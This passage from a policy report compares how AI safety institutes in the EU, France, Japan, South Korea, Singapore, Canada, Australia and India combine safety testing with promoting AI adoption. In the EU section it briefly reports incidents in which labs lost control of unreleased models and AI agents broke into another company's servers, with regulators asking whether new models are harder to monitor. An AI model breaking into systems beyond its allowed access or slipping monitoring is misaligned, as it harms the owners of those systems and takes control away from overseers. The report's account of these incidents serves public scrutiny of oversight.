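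The mandate may also have helped the office survive. The Trump administration revoked the Biden order that the office supported, yet kept the office and its tests. MacKenzie attributed this to support from both parties, industry groups and the public. Nobody can know whether an office devoted only to safety would have lasted, but one that companies want to keep has defenders in any administration. OpenAI's request for more funding for the office shows that it has industry support. The request could also be an early sign of regulatory capture, and a larger budget alone would not show whether it was.

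Opponents think goodwill has already failed as a basis for safety. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the other signatories argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also said that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. ARI had welcomed the office's new name in a 2025 article, but the two positions are compatible because a friendly testing office can be worth having and still be insufficient.

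ABC News compares the AI office with the federal agency for road safety, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards that car makers must meet. The AI office can run tests, but its standards are voluntary and it has stopped publishing its results. It could start publishing again without a new law, which would let buyers compare AI models on safety, as they do with cars, and reward the safer ones.

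Some duties in the mandate are easier to defend than others. Helping companies write standards draws on the same knowledge as testing, and companies can more easily follow a standard they helped write. Comparing American with Chinese models can produce good security research, as the GLM-5.2 assessment did. Resisting foreign regulation needs less of the testers' expertise and gives them a reason to play down what they find in American models. Congress or the president could give that duty to trade officials, who already argue for American companies abroad, and leave the office to test.

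## How does the European Union's AI Office combine enforcement with promotion?

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack, and it also has to get European companies and public services to use more AI.

### One office with two jobs

The European Commission created the office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect that February, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, its main law on AI. Under the decision, the office must develop ways to test large models, investigate possible breaches of the Act and help prepare the Commission's rulings. It must also "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" and contribute to the EU's competitiveness and growth. The Commission wrote of a "twin objective" and did not rank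 the two parts.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives legal powers to the Commission as a whole, and the office does the work of exercising them. The office is part of the Commission's technology department, DG CONNECT, rather than an independent agency, and it follows that department's annual plan. The Commission could rewrite the office's founding decision by itself, but changing the Act would require the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

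The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI* and an EUbusiness article describe what most of them do.

| Unit | Main work | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Investigates breaches, handles penalties and helps countries apply the Act in the same way | Enforcement |
| AI Safety | Identifies large-scale risks from advanced models and ways to reduce them | Testing |
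| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research and helps turn new models into products | Promotion |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Oversees the EU's AI strategy, encourages uptake and supports trials of new products | Promotion |
| AI for Societal Good | Runs international projects on subjects such as weather and cancer diagnosis | Promotion |
| AI in Health and Life Science | Works on AI in medicine and biology | Promotion |

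In July 2026 the office had 145 staff, with 34 in the compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). These two units, which handle enforcement and testing, had about half the staff. The other 73 presumably included managers and advisers as well as people who promote AI. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If it fills them all, about 60% of the office will work on enforcement and testing.

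The office's money is harder to divide between enforcement and promotion. The founding decision funds its operating costs from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, which also pays to spread the technology, so a new test and a new adoption project can compete for the same money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the British institute's initial £100 million. At least two of the office's staff left for the British institute in 2025. In October 2025, the Commission said it would mobilise about €1 billion for a single plan to increase AI use. That money goes mostly to outside projects, while a regulator's main cost is its staff, so the two figures are weak evidence of which side has more influence inside the office.

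Some posts cover both enforcement and promotion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the job of the new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, as covering "innovation and adoption" as well as the testing of models. One person can reasonably know about both, but the office's mandate does not specify which should come first if Abate is short of time.

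### How the powers work

The office's strongest powers concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. Companies that offer these models in the EU must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model.

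Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Meta has not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more questions.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers in the order it would normally use them. The office can first require a company to hand over documents and information about a model. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The company must then give the evaluators access, which can include the source code.

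If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can demand corrective measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. Before that, the office can open a "structured dialogue", in which the company may offer commitments. The Commission can make those commitments legally binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law.

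A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the limit is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The office also has to help young European developers grow, but this rule could threaten them more than it threatens large American companies. The Commission must, however, keep any fine proportionate.

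Withdrawing a model would also take it away from harmless users, and if the model were open-weight, an attacker with a copy could keep using it. Restricting particular uses or customers would reduce access less, but the office would need good tests to know which restrictions would work.

### What the office has done so far

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The office asked about cyber security, safety and copyright. It did not spare European companies at this stage, as it might have if it put European industry first.

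OpenAI and Anthropic have received the most attention because of their agents' break-ins that summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of both. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but that the office judged them insufficient. By late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

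By early December, the Commission had asked questions but had announced no evaluation, corrective measure or fine under the rules for general-purpose models. In September, a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had pointed out that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with actual incidents.

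It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the office therefore has no authority over the summer's tests. But the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is plainly operating in such conditions. The answer may depend largely on whether the model was already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the EU's law has the same gap as Britain's plan to regulate AI at the point of use.

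Campaigners want the office to move faster. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". In November, the Future Society, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their own models, since the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

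There isn't enough evidence to blame the slow start on the office's promotional duties. Four months is a short time for a complex investigation. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The office also has few investigators. And President Trump had just threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million competition-related fine on Google, a threat the office would have faced even if it had no interest in promoting AI.

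### Help for firms that build and use AI

The promotion work has mostly consisted of plans and funding. The AI Continent action plan of April 2025 aims to build up European AI, partly through public computing centres. The Apply AI Strategy followed in October and aims to get more companies, especially small ones, to use the technology. GenAI4EU supports new uses of generative AI in 14 industries and the public sector. Since June 2026 the Commission has also had a special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who is doing preparatory work for another strategy.

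The office's work on enforcement and innovation often overlaps. On 16 November 2026 the office briefed an advisory forum on both, and the next day the Commission held a summit on AI uptake.

Lighter legal duties may help a small firm more than a strategy does. The Act lets small firms that build high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, file simpler technical documents. Maximum fines for breaching the rules on AI systems are either a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, and small firms face the lower of the two while larger firms face the higher. A small firm with a turnover of €20 million that broke the rules for high-risk systems could owe at most €600,000 instead of €15 million. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU has since extended the Act's focus on supporting small firms to somewhat larger companies, called "small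 mid-caps".

Lighter paperwork need not weaken protection if it only removes duplication. But hiring software made by a small firm can reject a good applicant as easily as software made by a large one, and the harm to the applicant is the same.

A regulatory sandbox is a trial of a new product, meant to help firms without lowering the standard they must meet. The firm and a public authority agree on a plan, and the firm then develops and tests its system for a limited time while the authority supervises and explains what the law requires. At the end, the firm gets a report it can use as evidence that it complies. If it has followed the plan and the advice in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act during the trial. The firm still has to compensate anyone it harms, and the authority can stop a trial that becomes too dangerous.

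National authorities run most of these sandboxes. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* notes that the AI Office can now set up its own for the systems it supervises, chiefly those whose maker also built the underlying model. The office could learn a lot about these systems before they reach the public, but its staff might find it hard to punish a company later for a design their colleagues had helped develop. Having one unit run the sandbox and another investigate complaints would reduce that problem, provided the investigators were free to disagree with the sandbox unit's advice.

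### The Digital Omnibus as a test

The AI Office's enforcement and promotion roles conflicted most visibly when the EU amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the European Parliament approved it in June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of those duties as the Omnibus's most consequential change.

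High-risk systems are those that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, for example in hiring, education or credit. Their makers must manage the risks, check the quality of the data and make sure a person can oversee the system. These duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

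The Commission wanted the delay to reduce the burden on companies, and because the technical standards they would use to comply were behind schedule, as were the bodies that would check their products. A company that had to obey the law without the standards might spend heavily on the wrong measures or keep a useful product off the market. Small companies, unlike large ones, might not be able to afford to guess how to comply.

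Critics argued that late standards did not justify so long a delay. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions condemned the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, which included the Omnibus, as a historic rollback of digital rights. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of simpler rules but expressed concern about the postponement, and asked legislators to keep the original dates for some duties where possible. The delay may also have permanent effects, because the Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties begin only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that sells hiring software before December 2027 and makes no significant design changes could avoid the duties for years.

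The same law also made the Act stricter. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) lists two new prohibitions that have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that produces images of child sexual abuse. Parliament and the member states added both to the Commission's proposal after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. The AI Office will enforce the bans where the maker of an app also built the model, or where the AI is part of a very large online platform. National authorities will handle the rest.

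One piece of evidence suggests that the office's double role influenced some of this. On its web page about the office, the Commission lists the Omnibus among its "initiatives promoting the development and adoption of AI", next to Apply AI and GenAI4EU. The Commission had come to treat an amendment to a safety law as promotion, and the department that houses the law's enforcers was responsible for the proposal.

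But a Commission with a separate AI regulator could easily have proposed the same delay, because the standards were late and European companies and several governments had been asking for more time. The office also did not protect industry from its own powers, since the rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule. The Omnibus increased its authority by giving it exclusive supervision of some AI systems, which suggests a desire for more power at least as much as a desire for less regulation.

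The data protection authorities can be roughly compared with the Commission, because they saw the same proposal but had no duty to promote AI. They were more worried than the Commission about the delay. But their job is to protect people's rights, so they might have been too cautious, and the difference between the two views does not show which was right.

Parliament and the member states removed one way the double role could have affected enforcement. Under the original proposal, the duties would have started some months after the Commission decided that the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case it never did. The Commission would have been deciding when the duties began while under pressure to postpone them. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties cannot start early even if the standards are ready ahead of time.

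Outsiders could better judge the office's independence if the Commission published the compliance and safety units' advice whenever it proposed changing the Act. If those units had supported the delay because of the standards, critics would have much less reason for suspicion. If they had opposed it, the public would at least know that the other side of the office had prevailed.

### France's institute without powers

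France has kept testing separate from enforcement. In January 2025 it announced a National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), without creating a new legal body. INESIA combines the work of four existing organisations: the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. INESIA cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a model.

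Its work covers national security risks, technical help with applying AI rules, and the performance and reliability of models. Because they study performance and reliability, French testers have more reason than British ones to ask whether a model would be useful to a clinic.

INESIA still faces some conflict between promotion and safety. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's department for business steer it jointly, and they may disagree about what to test first. Its four members have their own budgets and duties, so it is hard for one minister to redirect all of them, but joint work is also slower to organise.

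If France found that a general-purpose model was dangerous, the finding would have to go to Brussels before anyone could use the AI Act's powers against the developer. That could be an advantage if the developer were Mistral, the Paris company that French governments have championed. INESIA would only have to report what it found, and officials outside the French government would decide what to do. Those officials also want Europe to have successful AI companies, but they answer to 27 countries, most of which have no comparable company to protect.

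## How do Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia tie safety work to adoption?

The institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. Their governments present safety work mainly as help, in the form of guides, free software and assistance with testing. This help should make people and firms more willing to use AI.

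*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Japanese Cabinet Office draft plan for strengthening the country's AI safety institute, sorts the world's institutes into three types. Britain and the United States test models inside government, the EU and France rely on law, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea use open-source tools and research communities to get AI into practical use. Japan wants to combine the strengths of all three. The third description fits Singapore well, but Canada mostly funds research and South Korea also has a broad AI law.

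### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that changed its English name to the Innovation Platform Agency in 2026. IPA answers to the Digital Agency and the industry ministry. The ministry also housed Japan's nuclear safety agency before the Fukushima disaster. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), 12 ministries and agencies and five technical bodies take part in the institute's work. Its head, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. She knows how a large company uses AI, but she also works for one of the companies the institute's guides are meant for.

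No statute created Japan's institute. The country's AI law, the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), mainly requires the government to draw up a national plan and sets up a headquarters to run it. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes the law's obligations on private firms as limited, including a duty under Article 7 to cooperate with the government. The law imposes no fines. Article 16 lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and the institute plans to give technical help with those investigations.

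The Cabinet Office's April 2026 draft defines the institute's purpose as having the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI, and making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. The institute would do this by spreading good AI products, helping Japanese industry through international standards, and preventing threats to national security. The draft does not rank these aims.

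Japanese officials worry about how little the country uses AI. 齊藤's *AISIへの期待* (2026), a Cabinet Office official's March talk on the government's hopes for the institute, opens with survey figures from 2024. Only 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China. Among firms, 55% used it at work, compared with at least 90% in Germany, the United States and China. But when the communications ministry asked non-users why, they most often answered that they did not need AI or did not know how to use it, and a safety institute can do little about either reason.

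The industry ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (METI, 2026), a spending plan for the institute, argues that Japan is poorly prepared for incidents involving AI agents and that this could discourage firms from using them. According to the plan, better guides and tests would give firms confidence and increase private investment in AI. Its targets are one guide, one tool for testing the newest systems, three datasets, one evaluation program and a design for a certification scheme. The ministry can easily count these products, but it set no target for how many firms would use them or how well they would catch serious faults.

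The institute's funding grew from ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 to ¥8.8 billion (very roughly $60 million) in the one for fiscal 2025. By comparison, that winter's economic package included more than ¥400 billion for AI measures. Supplementary budgets are passed one at a time, and in April 2026 the Cabinet Office was still looking for a stable source of funds.

Staff numbers have risen more slowly. The institute had 31 people in April 2026, including some who also worked for IPA or a research body. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, as in Britain, but the draft's timetable reaches only 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. To add staff faster, the Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend 13 officials. Five would work on data quality, certification and guides for fields such as health care and finance, and three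 would work on security.

The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute, with so few people, could not build its own evaluation tools or test models, and did not look for hidden back doors. The institute had drawn on the work of national laboratories and paid companies such as NEC to build a testing tool, then released the results under its own name. The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute had produced only safety guides for companies.

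Some of that work was still useful to firms. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) explains that companies had struggled to turn the institute's written guides into tests, which took specialist knowledge and trial and error. In September 2025 the institute therefore released a free tool with test questions and source code that firms could adapt. About ten companies then joined a group to suggest improvements. More than 30 organisations have taken part in separate working groups, two of which cover robots and health care. The institute has also published a guide to appointing a chief AI officer, which covers getting a good return on AI as well as reducing its risks.

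The institute attributed some of its difficulties to its structure. It called itself a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information, and said its many layers of management make it hard to respond quickly. Civil service pay also makes it hard to hire experts. Involving 12 ministries may stop any one of them from dictating the institute's findings, but it also makes it less clear who would have to act if the institute found a problem.

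*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published in July, directs the country's AI safety institute to test the most capable models for threats to national security. The government will create a process for the results to inform ministries' rules, and will keep the AI law under review. The plan also aims for almost all citizens to use AI routinely, and reports that 180,000 government employees already use it.

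When the Japanese government drafted its first plan in December 2025, it wrote that it was "crucial to dispel the public's concerns", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. A test can dispel a concern if it turns out to be unfounded or the developer fixes the problem, but it can also confirm the concern. Japan's plans are much clearer about dispelling concerns than about confirming them.

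### South Korea

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory that the science ministry funds. The ministry planned for about 30 staff. The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would be a partner to companies, not a regulator, and would help them deal with risks that could hold them back in world markets.

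South Korea's institute now has a firmer legal basis than the other four. Article 12 of the country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides for it. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the institute will oversee assessments of safety and trust. The science ministry enforces the Act and keeps the power to give companies orders.

The law firm Shin & Kim describes the Act as having a "dual objective" of promoting the AI industry and preventing harm. *Fintech 2026* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists Articles 13 to 26 as the basis for government support, including help for start-ups and special zones for AI companies. The text published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute also has an article on special support for small firms. Legislators later added an article on helping with the cost of using AI, a provision few other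 AI laws contain.

The duties on companies fall into three groups, as Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains:

| What a company offers | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Generative AI, or "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and label AI-generated content |
| A model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for handling incidents |
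| High-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results as far as possible, protect users and have people supervise the system |

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, according to Park (2026). In the EU, a large developer could owe hundreds of millions of euros. Korea can fine companies for failures such as not telling users about AI and, if they are large and foreign, for not appointing a representative in Korea. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order. A big company would lose far more by suspending a service than by paying the fine for ignoring the order, so the Act's force depends on whether the ministry is willing to give such orders and how it would enforce them.

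The ministry has promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it will generally not investigate or fine companies. The US International Trade Administration says the exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties already apply, but ordinary enforcement will start in January 2027 at the earliest.

Critics think the government has put growth first. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also added the word "Strategy" to the name of the National AI Committee, the law's central oversight body, which the article describes as a shift from oversight to economic growth. There was a practical case for a delay too. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* found that the government had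 not made enough progress in 2025 on the detailed rules and bodies the Act needed, so companies, as in the EU, would have had to obey a law before they knew exactly what it required. But South Korea postponed the fines and kept the duties, so someone refused a loan by an AI system can already point to a legal duty.

The ministry uses the grace period to help firms comply. It runs a help desk through an association of software companies and has published guidelines on topics such as how to decide whether a system is high-impact and how to make advanced AI safe. A small firm can ask the help desk, without paying a lawyer, whether the Act covers its hiring software. Because the association represents the industry, its staff have reason to prefer a narrow reading of the law, but also to make sure members comply before fines begin.

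The Act ties testing to sales. Article 30 allows the government to help small firms pay for safety checks and certification, and directs public bodies to give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI. Passing a check may therefore help a firm win customers, a more direct link between safety and adoption than the hope that tests will raise public trust.

### Singapore

In May 2024, Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million of public money to study subjects such as how to share data without exposing it. The institute has no legal powers over companies. It works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and is also responsible for developing the digital economy, so IMDA holds most of Singapore's dual mandate.

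IMDA also leads the testing service. It released a toolkit called AI Verify in 2022 and set up a non-profit foundation to look after it the following year. A second tool, Project Moonshot, came out in 2024 for applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Both are free and voluntary. Suppose a clinic wants to test an assistant that summarises patients' notes. The process would go roughly like this:

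1. The clinic decides which risks matter. IMDA's starter kit for these tests concentrates on made-up information, undesirable content, leaks of private data and weakness against malicious prompts.
2. Staff work through a checklist about how they manage the assistant, including who is responsible for it and when a person reviews its output. They keep documents as evidence.
3. A technician connects the testing software to the assistant and chooses ready-made sets of questions, or adds some based on the clinic's own work.
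4. The software sends the questions and scores the answers. The technician can also try to break the assistant's safeguards, by hand or with automated attacks.
5. The software produces a report, and the clinic decides what to fix and whom to show it to.

The clinic can do all this on its own machines, so patients' records can stay in the building. AI Verify does not certify that a system is safe, and nobody in government has to see the report.

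Many firms would want an outsider to do the testing. In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI, including Changi General Hospital and the bank Standard Chartered, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair chose the risks to examine, designed the tests and ran them on an application that was in use or soon would be.

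The organisers published four main lessons that May. Testers had to work out which risks mattered for each application, because a general safety score was a poor guide to the risks of a particular job. Hardly anyone had suitable test data, so people had to write realistic and awkward cases, often with AI's help. Testers sometimes had to look beyond the final answer. If an assistant gives wrong advice after searching a hospital's guidelines, for example, the tester needs to know whether it found the wrong page or misread the right one. Finally, testers needed AI models to grade the large number of answers, but had to check those grades against human judgment.

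The pilot produced lessons about testing but no failure rate for the 17 applications, so it is poor evidence of how safe such tools are. The participating organisations had also volunteered, and were probably more careful than most. IMDA thought the pilot useful enough to replace it in July 2025 with a permanent programme that also covers AI agents.

The institute at the university does more research than direct work with firms. In 2025 it helped publish the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities agreed by scientists from several countries, and it has led multilingual tests with the international network. Because IMDA supports the firms, the institute's researchers can study problems that no local firm has asked about.

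### Canada

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute is part of the federal department for innovation and industry and has no power over developers. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

Canada's government divided its safety institute's C$50 million between two kinds of research. CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, receives C$27 million to fund projects that scientists propose. The other C$23 million funds work by the National Research Council, a government body, on official priorities such as cyber security. The council also runs a C$100 million programme to help small and medium-sized firms build and use AI. The money for the institute and the programme came from the same C$2.4 billion package in 2024, and the institute's share was about 2%.

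Canadian firms have been slow to use AI. Statistics Canada found that 12.2% had used it to produce goods or services in the year to spring 2025, twice the previous year's share. Canada's AI safety institute does little to directly speed adoption. Its work includes a paper for the international network on how much testers should publish. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, it also joined the British institute in July 2025 in a fund worth about ¥3 billion for research on keeping AI in line with human values.

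One project does offer help to users. In 2025 CIFAR funded a team to develop free tools that help courts recognise evidence made by AI, such as a fake recording. The tools could be used by judges and people without lawyers, who could not easily pay for an expert. The team does not depend on AI companies as customers, so it can report that a tool fails without losing business. But a small firm that needs to check a chatbot this month will get more from Singapore's software than from a Canadian research grant.

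### Australia

Australia joined the international network as a founding member in 2024, a year before it had its own institute. In November 2025 the government announced an institute within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with A$29.9 million over four years. Its job is to test advanced AI and advise ministers and regulators, while the regulators keep their own powers. A week after the announcement, the government published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws. Ministers had previously spent more than a year considering mandatory rules for high-risk AI.

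The same department runs the National AI Centre, which helps firms adopt AI. The centre published guidance in October 2025, before the institute opened. It sets out six practices for firms, including testing and monitoring their systems, and has a simpler version for those just starting. The institute could supply the tests. Because the two bodies are separate, the testers do not have to persuade anyone to buy AI, though both bodies ultimately report to the same minister.

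Australia's institute has less than A$7.5 million a year. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, asked for up to A$100 million a year. She presented this as an investment in a fast-growing industry in which Australia could become a world leader. That argument may appeal to an industry ministry more than a warning about disasters would. It could also lead ministers to judge the institute by the business it creates, even though good safety research may not create any.

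### Does testing as a service help small firms?

The best argument for a public testing service is that testing has a high fixed cost. Suppose it costs $40,000 to write good test questions for a medical assistant. A hospital with 2,000 users would pay $20 per user, but a clinic with eight staff would pay $5,000 per staff member. If an institute wrote the questions once and 500 clinics used them, the cost would be $80 per clinic. No single clinic has a reason to pay for questions that 499 others can use, so the government is a natural provider.

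The clinics would still have some work to do. Singapore's pilot found that ready-made test data rarely fitted the application, and Japan's institute found that companies struggled to apply general guides. Field-specific tests, such as those Japan plans for health care, robotics, finance and education, would leave each firm less to adapt, but a clinic may have no staff who can run them.

So far these services have reached few firms. Singapore's pilot included 17 organisations that use AI, and Japan's working groups have had a few dozen members in a country with more than three million small and medium-sized firms. Free software may have spread further, but downloads do not show whether anyone ran a test or fixed a fault. It is plausible that the programmes widen safe use, but this is unproven because none has compared firms that received help with similar firms that did not.

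Most small firms buy AI instead of building it, and it would be wasteful for each of them to test the same product. Certification, which South Korea's law supports and Japan is designing, would let a supplier have a product tested once for all its customers. But certificates can quickly go out of date. Japan's institute notes that companies now replace AI products every month or every quarter, so a clinic could easily buy a certified assistant that has changed since its test. A useful certificate would have to specify the version tested and expire when the supplier changes the underlying model.

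Good testing will sometimes reduce adoption. If a clinic learns through testing that its AI assistant invents allergies and stops using it, the testing has worked, but the country's adoption rate goes down. A ministry that judges its testers by that rate would count this as a failure.

### Would a body that serves firms report bad results?

An institute that depends on firms to volunteer has little reason to embarrass them. If it publishes one company's poor results, others may stay away, leaving it with fewer participants to report to its minister. Firms can also stop using a tester they find too strict.

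An experiment in another field suggests this worry is justified. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported the results of changing this for a random half of the factories. Their auditors were assigned by lottery and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

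Defenders of the service model can reply that its purpose is to help a firm find faults before its customers do. A clinic that learns privately that its AI assistant invents allergies has good reason to fix it, since the clinic would have to deal with any patients it harmed. If the clinic expected the result to be made public, it might never run the test. The Gujarat auditors were checking whether factories obeyed the law, so the factories had a reason to want a false report. A firm that tests its own product for its own use doesn't benefit from a false result.

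This reply is convincing when a fault would hurt the firm or its customers, but much weaker when the harm would fall on strangers. A developer whose model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus may lose no customers, and fixing the problem could make the model less useful to biologists who pay for it. The reply also fails once a firm uses a test to win business. For example, a supplier that needs a certificate to sell to the Korean government is in much the same position as a factory in Gujarat.

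Governments could therefore set different rules for private checks and certification tests. A firm could keep the results of a private check to itself. For certification, the institute would assign the tester, pay it a fixed fee and repeat a sample of the tests. Singapore and Japan already have public bodies and outside testing companies that could divide the work this way.

Japan will have to decide soon how much its AI safety institute should tell the government about what it finds in private checks of companies' products. The institute plans to help companies test their products and also to give officials technical information that could keep high-risk products off the market. A company might reasonably ask whether staff are examining its files to help it or to inform officials. Clinics handle a similar problem by keeping patients' records confidential but reporting certain dangerous infections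 to the health authorities, as they are required to do. An institute could promise companies the same confidentiality and publish a short list of the faults it would have to report.

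## How is safety handled in countries that put wider access first?

India, China and Kenya all put wide use of AI first. India's government runs a large programme to give people computing power, data and training for AI, but its safety institute still has no settled form. An association represents China abroad on AI safety, and Kenya has a seat in the international network.

### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

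India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this was about $1.25 billion at the time. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* presents it as a way of "democratizing computing access" and building AI in India. The ministry of electronics and information technology is in charge, and a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, divides the money as follows:

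| Part | What it pays for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Cheap time on AI chips | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for new AI companies | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Courses, fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for public needs such as health and farming | 689.05 | 6.6% |
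| Datasets Platform | Shared data and models | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads | Running costs and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety tools, checklists and guidelines | 20.46 | 0.2% |

India's AI safety funding is about ₹4 crore (half a million dollars) a year, a twentieth of what the small American testing office receives. The government spent more than three times its five-year safety allocation on one summit in Delhi, which cost ₹65 crore according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*.

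Some of this gap is expected, since chips cost far more than research grants. But the safety allocation is small even compared with the subsidy for one company, Sarvam AI, a start-up building a large Indian model. Press reports collected by the blog veda.ng put that subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, nearly five times the safety allocation.

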